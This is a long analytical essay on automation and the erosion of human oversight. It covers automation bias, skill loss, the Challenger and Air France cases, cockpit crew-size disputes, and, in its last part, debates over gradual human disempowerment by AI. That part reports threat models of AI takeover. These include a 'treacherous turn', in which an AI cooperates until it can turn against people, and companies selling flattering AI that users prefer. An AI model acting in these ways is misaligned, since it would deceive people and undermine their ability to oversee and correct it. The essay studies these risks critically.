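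Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people write one short piece of code themselves, which took about 25 minutes, and produce another with a language model, which took about 15. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with the model and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. The tasks were very small, and the differences might be larger or smaller in a real project.

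Similar effects appear outside programming. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the largest, people who had practised fractions with AI solved 71% of the problems once they lost access to it, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Those who had mostly asked for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

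AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains faded among students who had AI do their writing. As in the other experiments, the effect seems to depend largely on whether people use AI to understand the work or to avoid doing it.

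Employers may find it hard to tell whether their staff can check an AI's work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. About 82% reported spending less time writing code, and their work had shifted towards directing and checking AI. They are becoming like Bainbridge's plant operators, and many learned to program before they had such tools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI use are much better evidence of how people apply existing skills than of whether anyone is forming new ones. A company could therefore see its output rise for years without learning that its newer staff can't check the work.

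### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

People with automation bias trust a machine too much, so they may follow its bad advice or miss a problem because it gave no warning. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, demonstrated both errors in an experiment. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users missed it 41% of the time, against 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

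Expertise only partly protects people from accepting a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience judged about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct 46% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%.

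Language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a course on using AI, but those given deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, ten people also admitted checking the model's code only superficially. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes the opposite mistake, in which doctors become reluctant to trust software after seeing it make errors.

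Deference is often reasonable, though. Suppose a machine is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer in 85%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree about 185 times:

- the machine is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 × 1,000 ≈ 143 cases;
- the reviewer is right and the machine wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 × 1,000 ≈ 43 cases.

The machine is right in 77% of the disagreements, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about a case should defer to it. If she always defers, she makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 150. She improves on this only if she can recognise some of the 43 disagreements in which she is right, perhaps because she knows a fact the machine lacks.

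Now suppose deferring gives her less practice, and her accuracy falls to 75%. The machine is then right in 86% of their disagreements, so deferring becomes even more sensible. Each decision to defer can be correct while she gradually loses the ability to catch the remaining errors. A test with planted errors could reveal this loss, but her override rate would not.

In the extreme case Bainbridge described, an organisation installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, then gives a person "an impossible task" by asking them to check the computer's judgement.

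### Years without an accident

A reviewer who sees a machine succeed month after month will probably come to think it safer, and she may be right. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how such confidence can go wrong. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin and cleared the shuttle to fly. When later flights caused more damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed in cold weather, and all seven people aboard *Challenger* died.

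Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their organisation's rules, and each decision seemed consistent with the one before. The process resembles Pauly's shifting baseline, except that nobody had forgotten the original standard and the engineers had documented every departure from it.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the disaster were weaker evidence of its safety than they seem. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that one could not reasonably rule out, roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 24 flights it is about 12%. A program that has made 1,000 decisions without a serious error could still make one in about every 330 decisions. The calculation holds only if conditions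 stay the same, so a clean record is weaker evidence about a machine after its owner gives it new work, as Boeing did when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

Vaughan's argument applies to automation only by analogy, and *Challenger* ended in disaster. Engineers also accept many small departures from a design that never cause an accident, and some of those decisions are correct.

### Blaming the person who is left

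The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She did neglect her job, but Bainbridge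 thought nobody could keep up that kind of monitoring for more than about half an hour. Patriot's operators, whom the Army had trained to trust the software, were in a similar position.

Blaming the operator can also strengthen the case for the next step in automation. In 2015 NHTSA reported that in 94% of the crashes it had studied, the last failure in the chain of events was the driver's. The agency warned that this did not mean the driver had caused the crash or was at fault. Promoters of self-driving cars nevertheless cited the figure as proof that human error causes nearly all crashes and that machines should therefore drive.

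Companies sometimes share the blame with the operator. Federal investigators of the Tempe crash also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to prevent inattention, and the Miami jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. Elish studied a small number of cases, so her research explains how operators can end up with the blame but not how often they do.

### The cost of going back

By the time people decide that a machine should not be making a decision, they may no longer be able to make it themselves. Suppose a bank has 20 loan officers who can judge an applicant without a score, and it loses 10% of them each year without replacing them. After ten years it has seven. If each can train one colleague every two years, and the new officers then train others, the bank needs about four years to get back to 20. After 20 years it has only two, and rebuilding takes about eight years.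 Once the last one leaves, nobody at the bank can teach the skill. The figures are invented and ignore departures during the rebuilding, but they illustrate how a choice can become harder to reverse without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

A skill is much easier to restore if someone else has kept it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. The Navy had dropped the subject about a decade earlier, but the academy could draw on the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. A stock exchange could not return to hand-carried orders so easily, because it would need a new building full of trained people and still could not handle today's volume of trading.

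### How aviation restored some manual flying

Aviation has resisted these processes better than most fields. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots held the nose too high until the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Elish used the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone because much public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. But the French investigators also examined the sensors, the cockpit displays and the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

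In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often, warning that constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft. A rule adopted that November required American airlines, by March 2019, to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly manually without reliable airspeed readings, the situation that the crew of flight 447 had failed to handle.

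Airlines could do this at a tolerable cost because they had kept the pilots and the controls. They also had simulators, and regulators could require practice through the existing system of licences and regular tests. Banks have no comparable duty to make loan officers judge applicants without a score, and software companies have no such duty to make programmers write code without AI.

The restoration is only partial. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate process for checking how well pilots could fly manually or monitor automatic systems. Casner and colleagues had found that pilots whose regular training included practice with puzzling instruments did no better than others when the instruments failed, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar faults. They suggested more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis,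 some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer.

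## When scrutiny did come, and what set it off

Airlines could restore some manual flying because they had kept their pilots, and unions had argued publicly for decades about how many pilots to keep. Automated ship guns, credit scores and trading programs caused no comparable argument for most of their history. The United States adopted rules for the decisions these systems make years after they came into use.

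| Case | First service | First American rule aimed at the machine's decisions | What prompted it | Question it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in weapons | 1980 | Directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 | Plans for more autonomous weapons | Do people keep enough judgement, and could the weapon attack by mistake? |
| Autopilot in airliners | 1930s | Pilots must be able to disconnect it quickly (in force by 1965) | Routine safety standards | Can the pilot overcome a fault? |
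| Autopilot in cars | 2015 | Order to report crashes, 2021 | Crashes | Is it safe? |
| Credit scoring | 1958 | Regulation B's standard for scoring systems, 1977 | Complaints of discrimination | Is it fair and statistically sound? |
| Algorithmic trading | 1976 | Stock exchange curbs on program trading, 1988 | The 1987 crash | Will it destabilise prices? |

The delays depend on which rule counts as the first. In trading, the delay is 12 years if the first rule is the 1988 curbs. If those seem too narrow, the next candidate is the 2010 market access rule, which makes the delay 34 years. The questions in the last column depend less on that choice. Only the weapons directive came close to addressing whether a machine should decide, and it exempted guns already in service.

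France did ask that question early. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the 1978 law that limited automated decisions. The French were reacting to a large new system with a memorable name, which fits the claim that conspicuous technology draws more debate than small steps do.

### From three in the cockpit to two

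Cockpit automation is a harder case for that claim, because it was gradual and people argued about it anyway. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the dispute over crew size to 1931, when federal rules first required a copilot on larger airliners. After a series of accidents, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry in 1947, and the next year regulators required a flight engineer on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload and approved the DC-9 jet for two pilots.

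Pilots' unions resisted the move to two-person cockpits. Arbitrators kept a third person in United's Boeing 737s in 1970, and pilots at the airline Wien went on strike in 1977 when it tried to remove theirs. The strike lasted until President Carter appointed an emergency board in 1979. In 1980 the FAA approved a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected again. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, an agreement to avert a walkout led to the presidential task force of 1981.

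Its three members held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and compared accident records. They concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third would not make it safer. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767, then still in development, if the FAA certified them properly.

McLucas and colleagues called the division of tasks between machines and people the fundamental question, but answered it in terms of safety. So did the union, which conceded that a third person might one day become unnecessary. Someone who objected to delegation itself would not have made that concession.

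The task force's findings also show how earlier small steps can support the next one. Jets with two-person crews had flown since the mid-1960s and made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures in 1980, so the task force could call the arrangement "not a new or radical departure from past practice". It also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to, which resembles Pauly's shifting baseline.

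The 767 offers a rough comparison within a single aircraft. Unions and a president became involved over the engineer's seat, while the flight management computer mattered mainly as a reason the seat might be unnecessary. One obvious difference is that removing the seat put people out of work. Thirty-five years before Boeing extended MCAS, McLucas and colleagues did recommend that the FAA develop procedures for judging how new systems change the crew's role and for monitoring software changes.

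### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. They cannot introduce this through an ordinary upgrade. European rules require two pilots in every jet airliner, and in Britain the minimum is part of legislation, as *Single-pilot airline operations* points out. The manufacturers therefore had to ask the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for new rules.

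The proposal extends an existing practice. European pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies, and the new arrangement would lengthen the absence to between two and two and a half hours. For EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined the risks with a survey, interviews and two simulator experiments. They found several problems:

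- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, and available sensors are less reliable.
- A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes.
- Nobody checks the work of a pilot flying alone.
- Healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours, and the pilot at the controls could not leave the seat.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that safety equal to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not show that reduced-crew operations are dangerous, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to help. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and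 new technology before going further.

ALPA and its allies had been campaigning against the proposal since June 2023. In *RCO Update*, a union article, Francis (2025) counts 190 House members and 35 senators who signed letters supporting the two-pilot minimum. The union credits its campaign for the delay, though the safety study alone gave EASA sufficient reason. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign on behalf of cabin crew, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

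Regulators showed little sign of moving towards smaller crews in 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* added 12 rulemaking tasks, including one on the changed product rule and one on crew alerts, but none on crew size. In the United States, the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain small Cessna jets, about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

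The unions' arguments are still mostly about safety, but they leave less room for better machines than ALPA did in 1981. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Francis also reports that EASA has redirected its rulemaking towards "Smart Cockpits", and that union leaders expect the old proposal to return under another name. Their suspicion is reasonable, because EASA's first proposed rules on AI cover systems that assist people or work with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Airlines could add such systems one at a time, until the second pilot had so little to do that removing that pilot seemed like a small step.

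### A commission on jobs

American politicians argued about automation much more broadly in the early 1960s. Unemployment had stayed above 5% for several years, and unions blamed machines for part of it. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, and Thomas Watson Jr., the chairman of IBM.

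In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission wrote that machines "eliminate jobs, not work". It attributed the high unemployment mainly to weak demand, but accepted that automation could ruin particular workers and towns. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find others, a minimum income and more free education. By then unemployment had fallen below 4%, and politicians had less reason to return to the subject, much as Downs's cycle would predict.

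This was a serious public debate about gradual automation, but its subject was employment. A clerk who added up points on one of Fair, Isaac's scorecards still had a job, even if the card now determined most of her decisions, so the change in her work would not appear in unemployment figures.

### Two ways to breed a plant

European law on crops shows how the novelty of a method can determine the level of review, even where no decision is automated. For decades, breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations, and kept the useful plants. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-528/16 that both methods produce genetically modified organisms, but that the law exempts only methods with a long record of safe use. A gene-edited plant therefore needed a full risk assessment, while an irradiated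 plant with the same trait did not.

A method's long record is weaker evidence about each new plant than about the method itself, since radiation produces different mutations every time. Like the American exemption for defensive weapons, the ruling let an established practice avoid the review that newer ones had to pass.

The EU changed course in 2026 with a law that exempts edited plants from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms if their few changes could also have come from conventional breeding (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Plants with more extensive changes, and those edited to tolerate herbicides, still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of the way breeders made them. The method still matters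 somewhat, because seed in the less regulated category must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. The law came into force in July, with a two-year implementation period (Brunton, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, 2026).

The comparison has limits, since Europeans had been arguing about genetically modified food for decades before the ruling. But it shows that legislators can choose to review a result. For automation, that would mean looking at how much a machine decides, regardless of how many steps led to it.

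### Five possible triggers

Five kinds of event could plausibly start a public argument about the role automation leaves to people. The table lists examples where that argument followed alongside examples where people mostly argued about something else.

| Possible trigger | An argument about people's role followed | People mostly argued about something else |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster | Air accidents before 1947; partly, the flash crash | Flight 655, the Patriot losses, the 737 MAX |
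| Visible removal of a person | The third and second cockpit seats | The decline of specialists on the New York Stock Exchange |
| A new name | "Killer robots"; "automation" in the 1960s | Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" |
| An organised group of losers | Pilots' unions; industrial unions in the 1960s | NASDAQ's dealers |
| An individual right to sue | SCHUFA | American lending cases; the Tesla verdict |

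Disasters don't explain the scrutiny well, because the argument after one usually ends with a repair or a new safety rule. It is hard to tell whether a striking name sets off scrutiny, because campaigners often choose the name, so it may be a sign that somebody has already organised.

The explanation that best fits these cases is that scrutiny came when automation visibly removed a human role and threatened an organised group. Pilots had a union and money, they could threaten to strike, and anyone could count the seats in the cockpit. Both conditions were present in both cockpit disputes, so these cases cannot show which matters more. But the organised group need not be under threat itself, since the campaigners against killer robots stood to lose nothing personally. A right to sue can also bring scrutiny. The woman in the SCHUFA case had no union and no disaster to point to, but her lawsuit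 made judges consider whether a credit score was a decision.

The cockpit disputes also suggest a sixth condition, a rule or contract that requires a specific number of people. Without the two-pilot minimum, manufacturers might have lengthened the permitted nap a little at a time. The claim about small steps therefore holds in a narrower form. Gradual automation seems to draw little argument about delegation until a step eliminates a position that a rule or contract requires and that someone will defend.

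The evidence for this is weak, because five triggers that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and there are only about nine cases, some involving the same union. The cases are also famous ones, chosen partly because their outcomes were known. Radio operators and navigators left airline cockpits as equipment improved, with much less public argument, although the loss of those seats was also visible. A fair test would start from a full list of automated decisions, including forgotten ones, and record which triggers were present in each before checking whether it was debated.

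### Lindblom's defence of small steps

A missing debate may not be a loss. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave the best-known reasons for thinking so in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials can't foresee all the consequences of a large reform or agree in advance on how to rank their values. They do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, try one, and correct it when it goes wrong. Each step produces evidence for the next, and a small mistake is usually easier to undo than a large one. People can also agree on a step without agreeing on principles. Lindblom also thought that most interests have a group that will complain if officials neglect them.

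Adopting automation before debating it can have benefits. By 1981, when a task force studied cockpit crew size, airlines had flown two-person jets for about 15 years, so it could examine actual accidents as well as predictions. A national debate in 1960 about whether computers should replace flight engineers would have had far less evidence. Automatic emergency braking also spread quickly and saved lives without anyone first settling whether a car should brake for its driver.

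But his argument depends on the harm becoming visible, and soon enough to affect the next decision. If a company changes its software every year and the harm takes five years to appear, it will have made five more changes before anyone can judge the first. The problem is harder to solve in credit scoring, because a bank finds out when a borrower it accepted defaults, but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It could check by lending to a random sample of refused applicants, at some cost. Otherwise it can learn from experience only which applicants it was wrong to accept.

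Mistakes must also remain practical to correct, which they may not be for a bank that has lost its experienced loan officers or a trading firm whose rivals won't slow down. Taking small steps is also a poor way to detect the risk of a rare disaster, as the shuttle's safe flights before *Challenger* showed.

Lindblom conceded that his method has no built-in way to protect every relevant value, and that some interests have no group powerful enough to defend them. Pilots had a union, ALPA, but people who would rather have a person decide on their loan, even if the score is accurate, have no equivalent. Their objection will never show up in a bank's records of defaults.

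## The argument that control over AI could be lost gradually

Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, AI could take away both protections Lindblom relied on, people's complaints and their ability to undo a mistake. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments as AI replaced them in many small steps, without any machine seizing power. They presented a version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which compares rival accounts of what losing control would mean, quotes their description of people left "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

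### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a similar outcome in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force could use it to reduce reported crime, which is different from reducing crime. At first people would notice the difference and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need other machines to correct them, and those machines would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thought there might be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure, partly because people really would get richer for a while.

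Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposed an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her account, there would be a focusing event, but it would come too late to be useful. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a collapse, so it is closer to the quiet history of credit scoring.

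### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Less obviously, governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers. A ruler who neglects his people too badly ends up with less revenue and a weaker army. If AI did the work, this pressure would disappear even if people kept all their legal rights.

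*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, compares this future to countries such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, whose governments depend largely on oil revenue. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. But both are monarchies whose subjects have little say in government, so a state can evidently meet people's material needs without giving them much influence.

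Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. Elections, courts and habit can hold a government to account even when much of its income comes from oil. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has always needed its citizens' work too. No modern state has yet managed without its people's work, so this premise remains largely untested.

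### Would machines replace people?

The next premise is that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost everything, including decisions, art and companionship. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records the objections that economic growth will increase demand for "human-touch" occupations and that complex work will still need human judgement. People may well keep paying for human nurses and musicians long after machines can do those jobs.

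Such preferences would protect people's incomes better than their influence. A country could employ millions of carers while AI ran its banks, ministries and army. Its government would still need the carers' votes, but the carers would contribute little to its revenue or strength.

People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams were more efficient, they could drive out people working without AI even if their work reflected human values less well. Each team would still include a person, but that person's control might be only nominal.

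Steady progress in AI doesn't guarantee gradual replacement, though. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies that mix people and machines can reduce the human share smoothly. But if some companies employ only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only companies all at once. Many people would notice, and that might start the debate that gradual change avoids.

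The argument holds that competition makes it hard to refuse to automate, because an organisation that kept people in charge would fall behind rivals that didn't, as trading firms found in the race for speed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the idea to public institutions. In its account, once officials regard human deliberation as an expensive delay, they cut it, people lose the ability to do it, and eventually nobody is able to challenge the machines. This sequence is theoretical, and people can interrupt it, as aviation regulators did with a similar one by requiring pilots to practise manual flying.

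The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), thinks the leading countries and companies could agree to hold back, because there are few of them and they will deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied in the comments that the parties would still have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and that some leaders might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. The threat of later punishment would also do little to deter a country that expected to gain a permanent lead by cheating once.

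### Owners and officials

People with no work to sell might still own the AI systems. Davidson argues that if these systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their owners, who are people. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. He expects a few people to become extremely powerful, and considers this a serious danger, but he does not expect everyone to lose power. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, supports the expectation of such concentration with Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, because rich people save more and can hire better managers.

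Kulveit and his co-authors replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can live on her wages, but without wages she would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed her. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, also doubts that people could by default live off a competitive AI economy while contributing almost nothing to it.

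People might even keep all their property and still become unimportant. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which AI systems accumulate capital of their own and respect everyone else's. Suppose people's capital starts at 90 and grows by 2% a year, while the AI systems' capital starts at 10 and grows by 10%. After 50 years they have

90 × 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 242 and 10 × 1.10⁵⁰ ≈ 1,174

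In this example, which uses invented growth rates, people become 2.7 times as rich, but their share of all capital falls from 90% to 17%. This outcome depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn. Davidson doubts they could save much, because companies would make more copies until an AI system's wages barely covered its running costs. A critic in the discussion replied that by this reasoning companies could never grow either.

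Legislators could refuse to let AI systems own anything, but some legal scholarship supports the opposite approach. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, mainly to settle who is liable for what they do. It considers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment, and answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that the remedies will be political. That answer works only as long as people still have political influence.

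Davidson also couldn't see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, would lose control of machines that did what they wanted. In reply, Kulveit gave the British monarchy as an example. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a large say in how much they collected and how to spend it, but now has almost none. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy had owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

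The monarchy is a weaker example of losing power unnoticed than it looks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so English kings knew they were losing power. The example does show that a title can long outlast the authority it once carried.

Kulveit's better argument concerns whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the institution, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served a particular president, that person could rule as a dictator. Davidson also fears that second concentration of power, so Kulveit and Davidson disagree mainly about the first case.

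### Losses that feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues think that people's losses of control over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. People who earned less would pay less tax, so the government would have less reason to protect their incomes. News and entertainment made by AI might also persuade them that handing over more decisions was good. Davidson asked why people's power in each area would not reinforce their power in the others, since they start with power in all three and their money decides which culture sells. Kulveit replied that culture also determines what people want to buy.

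A simple sum makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on a scale of 100, and each lost point leads to a further loss of *g* points elsewhere, after allowing for resistance. The total loss is

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.5, people eventually lose 20 points, and if it is 0.8, they lose 50. If it is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. Nobody has measured *g*, and there is no agreed scale.

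Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues in effect that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out whatever would make *g* small. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers, whereas Jedlička expects conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and Hollywood's writers have bargained over the use of AI. The people AI displaces may also be skilled professionals, who are often good at organising. He adds that Europe, China and the United States are unlikely to follow the same path because their institutions are so different.

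He is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is implausible. But resistance can fail. Parliament made smashing textile machines punishable by death in 1812, but the industry kept mechanising. Differences between countries would help only if a cautious country could stay cautious, and Christiano expected countries that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

### Whether people could change course

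*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence with no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI is therefore not the same as permanent loss of control. Christiano described on the podcast AXRP (2021) how both conditions might be met. Once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no alternative to those workers, and the system they had created would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change.

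Davidson thinks the slowness of the process is a reason to worry less, because people would see the problem develop, understand it better than anyone can now, and have powerful AI to help them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less optimistic about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had given up their authority. *Token Taxes* urges governments to tax AI while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

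Much of the risk depends on whether AI would warn people that they were losing influence. An aligned assistant could warn a president or a voter, and could represent her interests in negotiations too complicated for her to follow. But one participant in the discussion observed that leaders already ignore good advisers. Davidson himself sketched a scenario in which companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and people treat warnings from more truthful systems as political attacks. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

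The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit thinks AI could disempower people even if it does what its developers want and resolves conflicts between them tolerably well. Davidson would worry much less about such AI. Kulveit accepts that the danger would mostly disappear if AI served the considered interests of humanity as a whole.

Davidson adds that failing to hand control to aligned AI might be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Someone who wants good government might welcome a machine that governs better than people do, but anyone who thinks people should govern themselves would object even if the machine never made a mistake.

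Sudden dangers may deserve attention first. Davidson guesses that if people solve alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Duvenaud agrees that too little money goes into preventing a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates only until it is strong enough to turn against people, and says that research on gradual disempowerment is less ready to use extra funds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, regards the gradual version as what happens by default if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. The gradual danger can also add to the sudden one, since a society that had already handed its armed forces and infrastructure to AI would be easier to take over suddenly.

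### What the older cases add

The histories of guns, autopilots, credit scores and trading programs support two parts of the argument. Competition from faster missiles and faster trading firms pushed people out of decisions, and organisations handed over a great deal of control through steps that hardly anyone debated. A loan officer who signs whatever the scorecard recommends is in a similar position to Kulveit's king.

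These cases provide much less evidence about the other premises. Banks and navies still needed workers, customers and recruits, so the cases don't show how an institution behaves once it can do without people. Losses in one field also didn't spread to others. Automatic guns, for example, didn't make voters less powerful or borrowers poorer.

The cases also don't show that handing decisions to machines is irreversible. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, European judges decided that a credit score could itself be a decision, and American airlines had to retrain their pilots. Each machine did a narrow job, and the people who made the rules did not rely on it for their own work. But most of these corrections improved the machine or its supervision and left the decision with the machine. People kept the power to take decisions back but rarely used it, so we don't know how difficult taking them back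 would have been.

AI is more general than any of these systems. A bank could use one AI model to assess borrowers and write its software, while its regulator used the same model to inspect both. A mistake in the model could then affect both the lending and the inspection. Workers would also find it harder to move to jobs that AI couldn't do.

Credit scoring took 37 years to get from Fair, Isaac's first commercial scorecards to Freddie Mac's mortgage standards. Legislators are unlikely to have that long to respond to AI, but faster change should also be easier to notice, even as people's sense of what is normal shifts.

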